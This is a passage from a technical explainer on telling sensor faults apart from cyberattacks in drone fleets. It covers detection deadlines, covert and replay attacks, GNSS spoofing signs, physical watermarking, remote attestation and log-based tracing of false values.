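Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres per second towards a planned stop 5 metres short of a wall. A 6-metre position error would make it hit the wall. The drone needs 10 metres to brake, so the monitor has 19 seconds to detect the error if the drone is 200 metres from the wall, and 4 seconds if it is 50 metres away. The CUSUM with a threshold of 31 is normally fast enough at 200 metres but too slow at 50.

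*Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Akowuah and Kong, 2021) proposes a detector that adapts to this deadline. It adds up the absolute size of each residual and subtracts a drift term, which plays the same role as d. A small drift term gives quick detection but more false alarms. At every step, the software estimates the earliest time the machine could become unsafe, then looks up a drift term that should detect an attack before then. When the machine is far from danger, the detector can use a larger drift term, which reduces false alarms.

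The detector was tested on about 2.5 hours of recordings from a passenger car, with six kinds of simulated attack. Raising the drift term from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the detection delay from 0.3 to 1.4 seconds for attacks that added a fixed amount to a sensor's readings, and from 0.42 to 4.63 seconds for attacks that replayed old data. The detector missed no attacks within that range of settings.

The results are less clear on whether it can meet a particular deadline. In one test, a gradually growing error required a drift term of at most 0.25 to meet a one-second deadline. But the paper's table of delays gives 1.57 seconds for the same kind of attack with a drift term of 0.2, which would miss the deadline. The deadline estimate also starts from the current sensor reading, so if an attacker makes a speed sensor read too low, the car appears further from a dangerous speed than it is, and the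 software may set the deadline too late.

Other deadlines depend on navigation rather than obstacles. Wan and colleagues define a drone's "escape time" under satellite spoofing as how long its position error stays tolerable, at a chosen level of confidence. This time starts when the attack does, so a slow detector uses up part of it before the drone can respond. Halme and Koivunen describe a modified CUSUM that is optimal when the penalty for delay grows exponentially. It adds a fixed amount at each step, so the sum rises faster.

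Faster detection near danger causes more false alarms, which can add up quickly across a fleet. In the wall example, lowering the CUSUM threshold from 31 to 9 cuts the average delay to about 4 seconds, which would still be too late in many cases. False alarms would then occur about once every 150 tests. If the drones spent 1% of their flight time this close to an obstacle, they would produce nearly 100 false alarms a day. That is tolerable if each alarm only slows the drone for a few seconds, but not if each one goes to an operator.

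### Slow drift

An ordinary Kalman filter moves its estimate towards each fix, so a slowly growing error in the fixes can make the prediction wrong too. The examples so far left out this effect and treated the prediction as correct.

Suppose a filter moves its position estimate a tenth of the way towards each new fix, and the satellite error grows by 0.2 metres per second. The residual settles where the two effects balance, at 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 metres. After five minutes the fix is 60 metres wrong and the estimate is 58 metres wrong, but the residual is still 2 metres. The chi-square test almost never raises an alarm. The CUSUM does not climb steadily either, because the average z is about 2.4, below d = 3. With a smaller d the sum would climb, but slowly, and the threshold would have to be higher to keep false alarms rare.

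A better remedy is to compare the fix with an estimate that uses no satellite data, so that the full 60 metres appears in the residual. But the inertial sensors and camera measure movement, not absolute position, and their small errors accumulate. Wan and colleagues note that the uncertainty of such an estimate grows without limit while satellite data are missing. The monitor therefore has to widen its threshold in metres as the flight goes on, or occasionally check the estimated position against a known landmark.

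Slow errors can also destabilise the aircraft. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks*, tested a method for warning of this instability in simulation with PX4, a widely used drone autopilot. Their software runs outside the autopilot and reads its standard telemetry. A simplified motion model predicts the drone's next state from its current state and control commands, and the software measures the distance between the predicted state and the one the drone then reports. It averages these distances over a short sliding window and warns when the average exceeds its normal mean by 2.5 standard deviations.

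In 20 normal runs, the measure had a mean of 0.016 and a standard deviation of 0.006, which puts the threshold at 0.031. The researchers then introduced either a slowly growing error in the inertial sensors or small, irregular delays in the control loop while the drone hovered, moved slowly or followed waypoints. Warnings came an average of 6.8 seconds before visible instability with the sensor error and 5.1 seconds before with the delays. In the sensor-error tests, the median position error at the time of the warning was still below 0.12 metres. Normal flight produced no false warnings, even during aggressive manoeuvres.

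Several seconds would be enough for many drones to slow down or begin a landing. The comparison with existing detectors is less certain. The paper's introduction gives detection times for the sensor error of about 12 seconds with the method and about 42 with a conventional residual detector, but the results section reports only how long before visible instability the method detected the error.

The absence of false warnings in 20 runs is also weak evidence that a large fleet would have few. Even if about one normal run in seven produced a false warning, 20 runs would have a 5% chance of producing none. A Gaussian quantity exceeds its mean by more than 2.5 standard deviations about 0.6% of the time. At one test per second, that would mean nearly 9,000 threshold crossings a day in the invented fleet. Data from real flights would be needed to show whether the measure crosses the threshold less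 often.

The method does not identify the cause of the instability. It may also miss a false position that drifts smoothly, because the drone can remain stable while following the wrong course.

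## Checking the physical evidence

A single residual is not enough to identify its cause with certainty, because an attacker can choose an error that a broken sensor might also produce. Replacing a chi-square test with a CUSUM test changes only how soon the alarm comes.

Feedback makes the evidence harder to interpret. A controller that receives a wrong position corrects an error that does not exist, and the drone's response then affects the next measurement. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, argue that the effects of attacks and other disturbances are hard to separate when engineers look only at this loop as a whole. When engineers instead treat commands and measurements as one combined signal, they find that faults and attacks affect different parts of it.

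An adjudication layer therefore needs at least one more measurement that a fault and an attack would affect differently.

### Attacks that leave the residual near zero

Three classes of attack can keep the measurements that reach the controller in agreement with the monitor's predictions while the machine goes astray.

In a replay attack, an attacker feeds the controller measurements recorded during an earlier, normal period. If the machine was hovering then and should be hovering now, the recording matches the predicted measurements. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) simulates such an attack on a robot arm. Without extra protection, the detector's output never reached the alarm threshold.

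In a covert attack, an intruder alters both the commands and the measurements, so that the measurements hide the effect of the commands. The intruder might move a drone 5 metres east and subtract those 5 metres from its reported position. The intruder needs an accurate model of the drone for the two changes to cancel.

A zero-dynamics attack alters only the commands, without changing the measured output. For example, a monitor that measures only the average speed of a robot's two wheels will not detect an attack that speeds up one wheel and slows the other by the same amount, even though the robot turns.

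*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies attackers by what they know about the system, what data they can read and what they can alter. This helps an adjudication layer judge which attacks are plausible. Someone with only a radio transmitter near a drone may be able to falsify its satellite position, but cannot carry out a covert attack without also gaining access to its commands.

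Faults seldom hide this well. A worn motor changes how the drone moves, but nothing adjusts the measurements to conceal the change.

### A second detector on the machine

Xue and colleagues use that difference in the method they proposed in October 2025. It applies to a machine that exchanges commands and measurements with its controller over a network, where an intruder can alter both. One detector sits beside the controller and the other on the machine:

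- Controller side: r = yₐ − ŷ
- Machine side: rᵤ = uₐ − û

The controller-side residual, r, is the ordinary residual, calculated with yₐ, the measurement the controller receives. A large r means that the outputs do not fit the inputs. The machine receives the command uₐ, and a copy of the controller calculates û, the command that should have followed from the machine's own measurement. A large machine-side residual, rᵤ, means that the received command does not fit the controller's rule.

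Suppose a sensor on the machine breaks and reports a wrong height. The controller-side detector flags the mismatch between that height and the commands. But the controller and its copy on the machine both apply the usual rule to the wrong height, so their commands agree and rᵤ stays small. If an intruder instead alters the commands on their way to the machine and disguises the effect on the way back, r stays small but rᵤ grows.

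| Controller-side residual | Machine-side residual | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No fault or attack |
| Large | Small | Fault |
| Small | Large | Stealthy attack |
| Large | Large | Fault and stealthy attack together |

A simplified version with plain numbers shows why hiding from both detectors is so hard. Let the machine's output be G times its command, and let the controller respond to each unit of measurement with K units of command. An intruder adds aᵤ to the command and a_y to the measurement. Without noise, the residuals are:

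- r = G·aᵤ + a_y
- rᵤ = aᵤ + K·a_y

To keep r at zero, the intruder must choose a_y = −G·aᵤ. The machine-side residual is then (1 − KG)·aᵤ. This is zero only if aᵤ = 0, meaning there is no attack, or KG = 1, in which case the feedback loop has no stable response. With G = 2 and K = −0.5, a false command of 1 requires a false measurement of −2, and the machine-side residual is 2.

Real machines respond over time, so Xue and colleagues replace G and K with matrices that describe this behaviour. They show that the two conditions for staying hidden form a matrix of full rank, so only an attack of zero satisfies both. The result covers attacks that add to the signals, but it does not directly cover replay, which replaces the measurements. In practice, noise can still hide a small attack.

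In tests on a simulated drone, using a linear model of its motion, a covert attack set off only the machine-side detector, a fault set off only the controller-side detector, and the two together set off both. Replay also set off the machine-side detector. But when a fault occurred during the replay, the controller-side detector did not go off, because the recorded measurements hid the fault as well. A reading of "stealthy attack" therefore does not rule out a fault.

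The bottom row of the table can also be wrong. If an intruder changes a measurement without disguising the change, aᵤ is zero and both residuals grow. The table then indicates both a fault and an attack, although nothing has broken.

Xue and colleagues also adjusted the controller to make attacks stand out more in the simulations. They argue that this need not worsen control, because a second setting can compensate. That is an advantage over methods that disturb the machine to test it.

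### Where the two detectors can go wrong

The most important assumption is that the detector on the machine receives the true measurement and runs as designed, so it needs to be as separate from the machine's main software as any other safety monitor.

The copy of the controller also needs the controller's target. Xue and colleagues assume that this target is either zero or follows a fixed pattern, because the machine usually cannot receive it in real time. A drone on a preloaded inspection route fits this assumption. If an operator sends the drone somewhere else, the new command won't match the copy's prediction, and a legitimate instruction will look like an attack.

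The linear model is another limit. It can describe small movements around steady flight well, but a sharp turn or strong gust may produce a large residual in a healthy drone. Xue and colleagues leave nonlinear machines to future work.

The hypothetical fleet would also have a problem with false alarms. At the rate assumed earlier, 1 in 100,000 tests, the machine-side detectors would falsely report about 14 attacks a day, while real attacks occur about once every four months. Even a detector that perfectly separated faults from attacks would need a much higher threshold or other supporting evidence.

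The method also cannot recognise counterfeit satellite signals. The false position enters through the receiver, before the measurement reaches the network, so the controller and its copy both use it and their commands match. Only the controller-side residual grows, which the table classifies as a fault. The method is useful for finding interference on the links between a machine and its controller, but the drone with the wandering satellite fix needs other checks.

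### Comparing sensors that fail in different ways

On that drone, the inertial and camera estimates match each other but not the satellite fix. Because the two estimates rely on different physics, they are unlikely to share an error by chance, so the satellite fix is probably wrong. This comparison doesn't show whether the receiver is broken or is working properly on false signals.

The pattern of a position error can help distinguish a fault from an attack. A broken receiver may freeze, drop out, or report a speed that contradicts its changes in position, while counterfeit signals can produce a smooth track with a matching speed. Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, explain that a receiver using only false signals calculates a wrong but internally consistent position, speed and time. If it mixes false signals with genuine ones, it may instead report a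 large uncertainty or lose its fix, much as a faulty receiver would.

Crude attacks can also look like breakdowns. In *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, Psiaki and Humphreys describe a test in which false signals made a cruising yacht's receiver report a speed of over 900 knots and a position 23 kilometres below sea level. The yacht could not exceed 16 knots, so the crew easily recognised the readings were false. If they had not known about the test, they might reasonably have blamed the receiver.

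Many cross-checks rely on a physical invariant, a relationship that the laws of physics require to hold. In *Physical Invariant Based Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Akowuah and Kong give the example of a car rolling downhill while its satellite receiver reports that it is stationary. They attribute the contradiction to spoofing, but a frozen receiver would produce the same one, so the invariant can show that a measurement is false but not whether an attack or a fault caused the error.

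The timing of an error only sometimes helps identify its cause. An error that starts when a drone enters a particular area and stops when it leaves suggests a cause outside the drone, but that cause could be a reflective building or a transmitter.

Inertial sensors alone can reveal a sudden jump in the position reported by satellite navigation, but not a slow drift, because their own errors accumulate too quickly. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. With an error of 0.05 metres per second squared, the inertial estimate is wrong by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. A satellite navigation error that grows by 0.2 metres per second reaches only 12 metres in that minute.

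Comparing speeds avoids some of this accumulation. *GPS Spoofing on UAV* (Restivo, Dodson and colleagues) describes a method that estimates a drone's velocity from its camera and inertial sensors and compares it with the satellite velocity. If each one-second comparison has a random error of 0.3 metres per second, averaging over a minute reduces the error to about 0.04, which is small enough to reveal a steady difference of 0.2 metres per second.

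A camera fault could also cause the difference between the camera and satellite speeds. A downward-facing camera measures how fast the ground moves across the image, and the software multiplies this by the drone's height to calculate speed. If the height is 2% too large, a drone flying at 10 metres per second appears to fly at 10.2. Slowing down can help distinguish this error from an attack, because the error shrinks with the drone's speed and disappears in a hover, while a satellite position that an attacker is moving steadily may continue to drift.

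Cameras also need visible features, so they work poorly over calm water or in fog. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) notes that small drones typically lack the spare sensors needed to compare readings robustly. Restivo and colleagues add that checks using existing hardware are cheap but generally easier for attackers to bypass.

### Signs in the satellite signal itself

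A satellite receiver's internal data can show whether incoming signals are genuine, regardless of the position calculated from them. The receiver automatically adjusts its amplification to suit the incoming radio power, so the amplifier setting gives a rough measure of that power. Psiaki and Humphreys regard a sudden rise of more than 1 or 2 decibels (about 26% or 58%) as a possible sign of spoofing. A damaged antenna usually weakens the signals. A nearby transmitter can also raise the power without any attack, so a rise is stronger evidence of spoofing when the calculated position also changes.

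The strength of each satellite's signal relative to background noise can also help reveal spoofing. Genuine signals vary in strength with the satellite's height above the horizon and with atmospheric conditions. *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026) lists unusually strong and uniform signals as a sign of spoofing. According to *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025), a transmitter that covers a wide area cannot match the expected strength at every location.

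The direction a GPS signal comes from is harder to fake. Genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, while a simple spoofer sends all its signals from one place. A receiver with several antennas can tell the difference because a signal reaches each antenna at a slightly different point in its wave cycle. Psiaki and Humphreys write that a good receiver can measure that point to about one-fortieth of a cycle. A GPS wave is about 19 centimetres long, so the error is about 5 millimetres. With antennas 10 centimetres apart, that gives the direction to within about 3 degrees.

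The receiver's clock provides another check. A satellite receiver calculates its clock's error along with its position, and each type of clock drifts at a typical rate, so a sudden jump or unusually fast drift may be a sign of false signals. A failing clock can also cause these changes, but its error affects the signals from all satellites equally, so the receiver can usually separate it from the position, which stays correct.

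| Check | What a fault or the surroundings may show | What counterfeit signals may show | When they look alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total power | A fall when an antenna fails | A sudden rise | Another transmitter is nearby, or the false signals are weak |
| Strength of each signal | Differences between satellites; buildings block some | High, nearly equal strength | The attacker matches the expected strengths |
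| Direction | Signals from across the sky, with some reflections | All signals from one direction | The attacker uses several transmitters |
| Clock | Fast drift, with a correct position | A jump or fast drift, with a false position | The attacker changes the time and position slowly |

Psiaki and Humphreys also describe distortions that appear when genuine and false signals overlap in the receiver. Reflections from buildings produce similar distortions, and the distortions from an attack may disappear once the false signal has taken over. Very strong false signals cause little distortion, but the power check can catch those, so the two checks are more useful together.

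One paper rates 13 detection methods against 13 types of attack. It gives power monitoring, combined with a search for sudden jumps in the signals, a high chance of detection for only one type. It gives multiple antennas a high chance for eight types and an intermediate chance for the other five. These ratings are expert judgements rather than measured rates, but they suggest that multiple antennas are worth their extra weight on drones that fly where spoofing is likely.

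Many receivers don't provide all the data needed to detect spoofing. Argo and colleagues report that Android phones give software access to the amplifier setting and signal strengths, but not to the raw signal, and lack the antenna arrays needed to measure direction. They found little evidence that smartphones can detect or resist spoofing. Fleet operators should check what a drone's receiver reports before buying it, because the adjudication layer cannot recover missing data later.

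Even strong evidence of false signals does not prove hostile intent. At a satellite-navigation conference in Portland in 2017, a signal simulator accidentally leaked its output. According to Argo and colleagues, phones within about 10 metres picked up the simulated signals and showed the wrong date or time. A drone in the same room would have needed to stop relying on its receiver immediately, just as it would under attack, but the correct diagnosis would have been a fault in someone else's equipment.

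### Testing the machine with a secret signal

Making a drone hover to expose a camera error is an active test, because it changes the drone's behaviour to see whether the measurements change as they should. Physical watermarking does this continuously. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. Live measurements contain the machine's response to that signal, while a recording from an earlier flight contains the response to an older one.

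Suppose the controller of a hovering drone adds a random shift eₜ to the commanded movement every second. The monitor knows the shift and includes it in its prediction, so the residual normally contains only noise. If the measurements come from a recording made τ seconds earlier, the residual becomes:

r = eₜ₋τ − eₜ + noise

The monitor multiplies each residual by the current shift and averages the products. In normal flight, the average is close to zero because noise is unrelated to the secret signal. During a replay, it settles near −σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the shifts. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes this relationship more generally.

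For a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 and noise with a standard deviation of 3 metres, the monitor must average roughly 18 × (3/σ)² measurements, where σ is the standard deviation of the shifts in metres. At one measurement per second, it would detect the replay after nearly eight minutes with shifts of 0.6 metres, and after a little over a minute with shifts of 1.5 metres. Few inspection drones could take sharp pictures while moving that much. With a sensor accurate to 3 centimetres, shifts of only 0.6 centimetres would give the same eight-minute delay, so watermarking works much better with precise sensors than with ordinary satellite positioning.

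*Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) measures how much watermarking worsens the control of a system with two flow pumps. Its score combines departures from the target with the effort of correcting them, so lower is better. The score was 0.79 without a watermark and 1.04 with an ordinary random one, an increase of 32%. A watermark that delayed the feedback signal raised the score by only 10%, to 0.87, and made the replay faster to detect.

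Adapting a watermark's strength can reduce how much it disturbs normal operation. *DynaMark* (2025) describes software that learns by trial and error how strong the watermark signal should be at each moment. On a real stepper motor, it distinguished replayed measurements from the motor's actual response with only slight disturbance.

Vehicles are harder to check because their response changes as they turn and accelerate. Porter, Dey and colleagues account for this in *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2020) by using a model that changes with the vehicle's motion. Their detector checks whether recent residuals are correlated with the watermark or have an unusual spread. It repeatedly detected replay attacks on a detailed simulated car and on a one-tenth-scale rover.

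There is some evidence that watermarking finds attacks that other tests miss. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) compares it with three other detectors, including the chi-square test and the CUSUM. All four performed similarly when judged by how much an attacker could do without raising an alarm. On a real system, however, watermarking was the only one of the four to detect one class of attack.

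*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) describes an experiment in which replayed camera images showed a robot arm moving safely away from a person's arm while the real gap was shrinking. A Simplex system stopped the robot once the watermark test's confidence in an attack stayed above 90% for long enough. Of 30 stops, 28 came after the attack had begun and two came before it. Such false alarms may be acceptable for a robot that can pause, but they would be more disruptive for a drone that has to land.

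Faults can also fail the watermark test. Neither a frozen sensor nor a dead motor responds to the secret signal, so both produce a negative average, as a replay does. A replay also contains the old shift eₜ₋τ, so the monitor can distinguish it from a fault by comparing the residual with its record of past watermarks. A match at one particular delay is strong evidence that the measurements are old. A frozen sensor or a dead motor would not produce such a match.

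Old measurements can come from an attack or from a software fault that repeatedly sends stale data, and the layer would have to examine the software to find out which had happened. The test can miss an attack if the intruder can read the commands, because the watermark is then no longer secret and the intruder can include the correct response in the false measurements.

Psiaki and Humphreys describe a similar test for aircraft that uses the small movements caused by wind and steering. Inertial sensors record these movements, and genuine satellite signals should contain matching variations. A spoofer would find the movements difficult to predict, so missing variations suggest that the signals are false. Unlike a watermark, this test doesn't reduce control performance, but it would be of little use on a drone that is hardly moving.

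### When the camera works but the scene misleads

An attacker can also mislead a machine without altering its signals. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) showed that a patterned umbrella could make camera drones misjudge their distance from a person they were following and fly dangerously close. UC Irvine (2026), the researchers' university, reports that the attack worked on three commercial drones and that the team informed the manufacturers.

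No component is faulty in such a case. The camera records the scene accurately, the controller follows its usual rule and the drone moves as commanded, so both detectors that Xue and colleagues propose may fail to raise an alarm. The satellite position is correct too. A separate distance sensor could reveal the error, as could a person comparing the drone's position on a map with the camera picture.

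## Checking software, logs and the rest of the fleet

Physical checks can show that a drone's reported position is wrong without showing why. A bug in the receiver's software, a bad update and an intruder in the autopilot could all produce the same error. To distinguish between them, the adjudication layer has to check what software the drone is running, what data passed between its components and whether other drones have the same problem.

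### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a machine gives another computer evidence of the software it is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe a general architecture for it. The machine produces the evidence, a verifier assesses it, and whoever relies on the result decides what to do. In a drone fleet, the verifier could run on a ground server and pass its results to the adjudication layer. A typical check has four steps:

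1. The verifier sends the drone a challenge, a random number that it has not used before.
2. A protected component on the drone computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The component signs the hash and the challenge with a secret key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the hash with its reference values for approved software.

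The challenge prevents an intruder from reusing a reply that the drone gave before the intrusion.

Measurement can begin when the machine starts. Code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system before starting it. A drone contains several small computers, and each needs its own check. Khan, Kim and colleagues (2021) found in *M2MON* that the Wi-Fi module of one commercial drone, the 3DR IRIS+, installed updates without checking their integrity. Attesting only the main processor would not reveal a compromised module.

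### What attestation can miss

A failed check does not prove an attack. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating-system updates caused attestation failures. If the invented company updated all 50 drones before adding the new version to the verifier's list, all 50 would fail the check even though no one had attacked them. Ruffin and colleagues also found five weaknesses that let attackers evade this type of check.

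A drone that passes the software check is running the expected code, but that code may be defective or working with false inputs. A drone following counterfeit satellite signals still passes, as does one with an approved but defective update, like the one that gave Amazon's drones a wrong altitude. If an attacker tampers with an update before the supplier calculates its reference value, that value will match the malicious code and the drone will pass.

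Some attacks leave the stored code unchanged. Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *SoK: Runtime Integrity*, explain that an intruder who exploits a memory error can make a program run its own instructions in the wrong order. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024) notes that classic attestation does not detect this. Control-flow attestation adds a signed log of the path the program took, so the verifier can look for jumps that the program should never make.

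A permitted path taken at the wrong time is harder to judge. If a drone enters its "landed" routine at 200 feet, an intruder may have altered the height stored in memory, or a faulty sensor may have supplied the wrong height. The path through the program could be the same in both cases, so the verifier also needs the sensor data. Ammar and colleagues add that some methods do not guarantee delivery of the log, so a compromised drone could withhold it.

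Evidence can also be too old to use. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, studied a simulated emergency vehicle that requests a green light from a real roadside computer. The computer must show that its software is intact before it can grant the request. Their scheme either grants the request or refuses it for one of three reasons: the integrity check failed, the evidence was too old, or the decision came too late. For an adjudication layer, only a failed check is evidence of altered software, while old evidence or a late decision leaves the cause undetermined.

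In 50 trials, the decision took 423 milliseconds on average and no more than 559 milliseconds in 95% of cases. The age of the evidence was a bigger problem, because the computer renewed it every two seconds and its settings allowed gaps of up to ten seconds. At 110 kilometres per hour, a vehicle travels 61 metres in two seconds and 306 metres in ten.

Nikou and colleagues require the evidence to be no older than the time left to act. The minimum distance for a decision is then

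d = v(L + A)

where v is the vehicle's speed, L is the decision time and A is the age of the evidence when the request arrives. With the same 0.56-second decision time, a drone flying at 10 metres per second would need about 26 metres if the evidence was two seconds old and 106 metres if it was ten seconds old, plus 10 metres to brake. At 50 metres from a wall, only the newer evidence would be usable. A fresh challenge would avoid the problem of age, but the drone would need time to measure its software and reply.

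An attacker who cannot forge the evidence may still be able to delay it. When the researchers flooded the network with messages, the average decision time rose to 539 milliseconds. They ran only seven such trials, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

### Watching the boundary between software and hardware

An intruder who wants to change how a drone flies usually has to affect its communication with sensors, radios or motors. On many small processors, software communicates with these devices by reading and writing particular memory addresses. The M2MON monitor checks every such access.

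In the drone that Khan and colleagues used, the operating system originally ran with full privileges. M2MON takes over the privileged mode and makes the operating system and flight software request access to devices. It has about 3,400 lines of code, compared with 3.1 million in the operating system, so engineers can examine it much more thoroughly.

A firewall built on M2MON learns from recordings of normal operation which addresses the software uses for each device, in what order and how often. The last column below adds innocent explanations that an adjudication layer would have to consider.

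| Activity | Normal operation | During the attack | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the system timer | Only at start-up | Again in flight | A software bug |
| Reading the barometer | One read per measurement | Repeated reads | A defective driver |
| Receiving satellite-orbit messages | At most 8 in three minutes | At least 12 in three minutes | The receiver is finding its satellites again |
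| Accessing the radio connection | Average interval of about 222 ms | Average interval of about 122 ms | A second authorised transmitter is on |

Khan and colleagues report that their system can defend against eight kinds of attack. They demonstrated seven on the drone and relied on earlier research for the eighth, false sensor values. Replayed radio commands lasting less than two seconds produced no detectable change.

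The firewall treats behaviour that was absent from the normal recordings as malicious. That may be acceptable for blocking a dangerous command, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether an attack occurred, because a rare fault can also produce new behaviour. The researchers triggered all of the autopilot's flight modes and fail-safes, and only the radio pattern changed, but component breakdowns could still produce patterns they never recorded.

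The satellite-message limit also needs more testing. It came from five hours of normal operation, or 100 three-minute windows. The invented fleet's flights fill 8,000 such windows a day. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 could easily have gone unnoticed in that sample, yet it would give the fleet 80 false alarms a day. A three-minute count is too slow for a drone that may hit a wall in seconds.

M2MON increased the average running time of the autopilot's tasks by 8.85%, and the firewall version by 16.59%. The only task that missed its deadline also missed it without M2MON. These tests used fewer than 20 rules. With about 80 rules, one task began to miss its deadline. Complex analysis would therefore have to run on another processor or on the ground.

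When M2MON's firewall detects an attack it cannot block, it can first trigger the autopilot's own fail-safe. If the suspicious activity continues, M2MON registers that as a failure by the autopilot to respond and can send a signal to release a parachute. The researchers checked the signal but did not test a real parachute.

### Comparing commands and network records

Many drones exchange messages with their ground stations using a protocol called MAVLink. Each message contains a sequence number and the sender's identity, and may carry a signature. A gap in the numbers usually means messages were lost. Two overlapping sequences under one identity suggest a second sender, although a restarted ground station can also begin a new sequence.

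Comparing records from different computers helps locate the problem. If the drone received a command that the ground station has no record of sending, the command may have come from elsewhere. If the station sent a command that the operator did not give, the station's software or the operator's account needs investigation. Missing records can also cause either mismatch, so the layer should first check that both logs are complete.

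A valid signature does not make a command safe, because a compromised ground station may be able to sign whatever it sends. A monitor can also check whether the command makes sense in the drone's current state. An order to stop the motors while the drone is 60 metres up should raise an alarm, but the cause may be an operator pressing the wrong button rather than an attack.

The monitor needs protection from compromised software on the drone. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) write that earlier defences dealt with a compromised ground station or compromised drone software, but not both. Their design combines monitoring with seL4, a small operating-system kernel that isolates software components from one another. Logs also need protection, preferably by copying them to a separate computer before an intruder can alter them.

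Useful evidence is sometimes available but unused. Khan and colleagues found that their drone's satellite receiver could warn of possible spoofing, but the autopilot, ArduPilot, ignored the warnings.

### Tracing a wrong value through the software

Ahsan and colleagues developed a method for electricity networks that combines several of these records to find where a wrong value first appeared along the path from a physical measurement to a control command.

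The analysis starts with the program variables that hold the measurements named in an incident report, such as the power output of one generator. Software traces these variables backwards to where the data entered the program and forwards to the message that controls the equipment. This is a form of taint analysis, which follows untrusted data through a program. For example, if x comes from outside the program, then z = x and w = y + z also depend on outside data.

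The result is a graph of the variables and their connections. The software removes less important steps, which reduced the graph in the case studies from 57 nodes to 41. A human analyst then uses the recorded sequence of events to choose the paths related to the incident.

Along these paths, the software looks for two kinds of pattern. For the first, it compares a value across the field measurement, the network packet and the application's log, and checks whether the value is unusual for normal operation. For the second, it checks how variables inside the program change with their inputs. If an input is 10% too high, a variable that simply copies it should also be 10% too high. A different change suggests that something altered the value inside the program. The analyst considers all the matches and decides on the most likely cause.

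The researchers tested the method on five invented incidents. The numbers in the table are the magnitude of one electrical measurement.

| Case | Field measurement | Packet and application log | Program variables | True cause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,972,302 (abnormal) | Same | Changed as expected | Fault | Fault |
| 2 | 1,156,740 | 1,430,308 | Changed as expected | False data injected on the network | False data |
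| 3 | Normal | Normal | Unexpected change in reactive power | Memory attack | Memory attack |
| 4 | 1,243,590 (slightly unusual) | Same | Unexpected change in active power | Memory attack | Memory attack |
| 5 | 1,972,302 (abnormal) | 1,896,739 | Changed as expected | Fault, disguised by an altered packet | False data |

Case 4 shows why the program variables matter. The three outside records agreed on an unusual value, as they did for the fault in case 1. Only the unexpected change in a later calculation pointed to interference with the program's memory.

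In case 5, a real fault had made the field measurement abnormal. An attacker then changed the packet slightly, so the records no longer agreed. Records must agree to match the pattern for a fault, so the software found only the pattern for false data, and the analyst missed the fault. The verdict was partly right, because someone had altered the packet, but an operator who acted on it might have secured the network and left the broken equipment in service. A better rule would test the field measurement separately and allow the verdict to include both causes.

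The method has two other weaknesses in separating faults from attacks. A programming error can also change a variable unexpectedly, so the "memory attack" pattern does not prove that there was an attacker. And if a sensor receives counterfeit signals, the same false value appears in all three records, so the attack looks like a fault.

The five cases show how the reasoning works but not how often it would be right, because Ahsan and colleagues created the event records themselves and did not measure accuracy on a larger set. They expect noise to cause some wrong matches. Lost program logs are often tolerable because an error usually carries through to later variables, but lost field measurements or packets can undermine the diagnosis. Small clock errors should do little harm, since the patterns depend on the order of events.

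### Making the method fast enough for a drone

For a drone 50 metres from a wall, the layer may have four seconds to detect a position error, which is too little time for an analyst to read code and select paths. Engineers would have to build the graph before flight, once for each software version, and mark the paths from every important sensor to the motors. They would also need to replace the analyst's final judgement with tested rules that can return "undetermined".

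During flight, a separate onboard component could record the value leaving the sensor, the value reaching the autopilot, the estimated position and the motor command. Comparing these few values would take far less time than analysing the whole program. The ground station could examine the remaining variables while the drone slowed down.

The layer's test for unusual values would also need to compare each value with a prediction for the current manoeuvre, rather than with one histogram for all normal flights. For example, a height of 60 metres is normal during an inspection but alarming just after a command to land.

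Feedback may make nearly every variable look abnormal within about a second of a false position. The order in which the variables changed is then the best clue to the source, so the onboard records need closely matched clocks.

### Comparing the fleet

Other drones can provide evidence that one drone's records lack. If one drone's satellite fix wanders while nearby drones with the same receiver and software are unaffected, a local fault is a reasonable first guess. But an attacker may have targeted that drone, or it may be the only one within range of a transmitter. It may also be the first to meet the conditions that expose a bug in the software they all share.

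Sometimes there are no nearby drones to compare. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) describes an S-100 drone that crashed during a test flight in South Korea in 2012, killing one person. The South Korean military reportedly investigated whether North Korean interference with satellite signals had caused the crash. The fact that only one aircraft was lost could not by itself rule out interference.

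When many machines in one area develop position errors together, interference is a more likely cause, as with the Ukrainian drones that strayed into the Baltic states. But machines in one area can also fail together without an attack, as when San Francisco's power cut stalled many Waymo taxis. Drones at one site may share a ground station, a map or a source of position corrections, and an error in any of these could affect them all.

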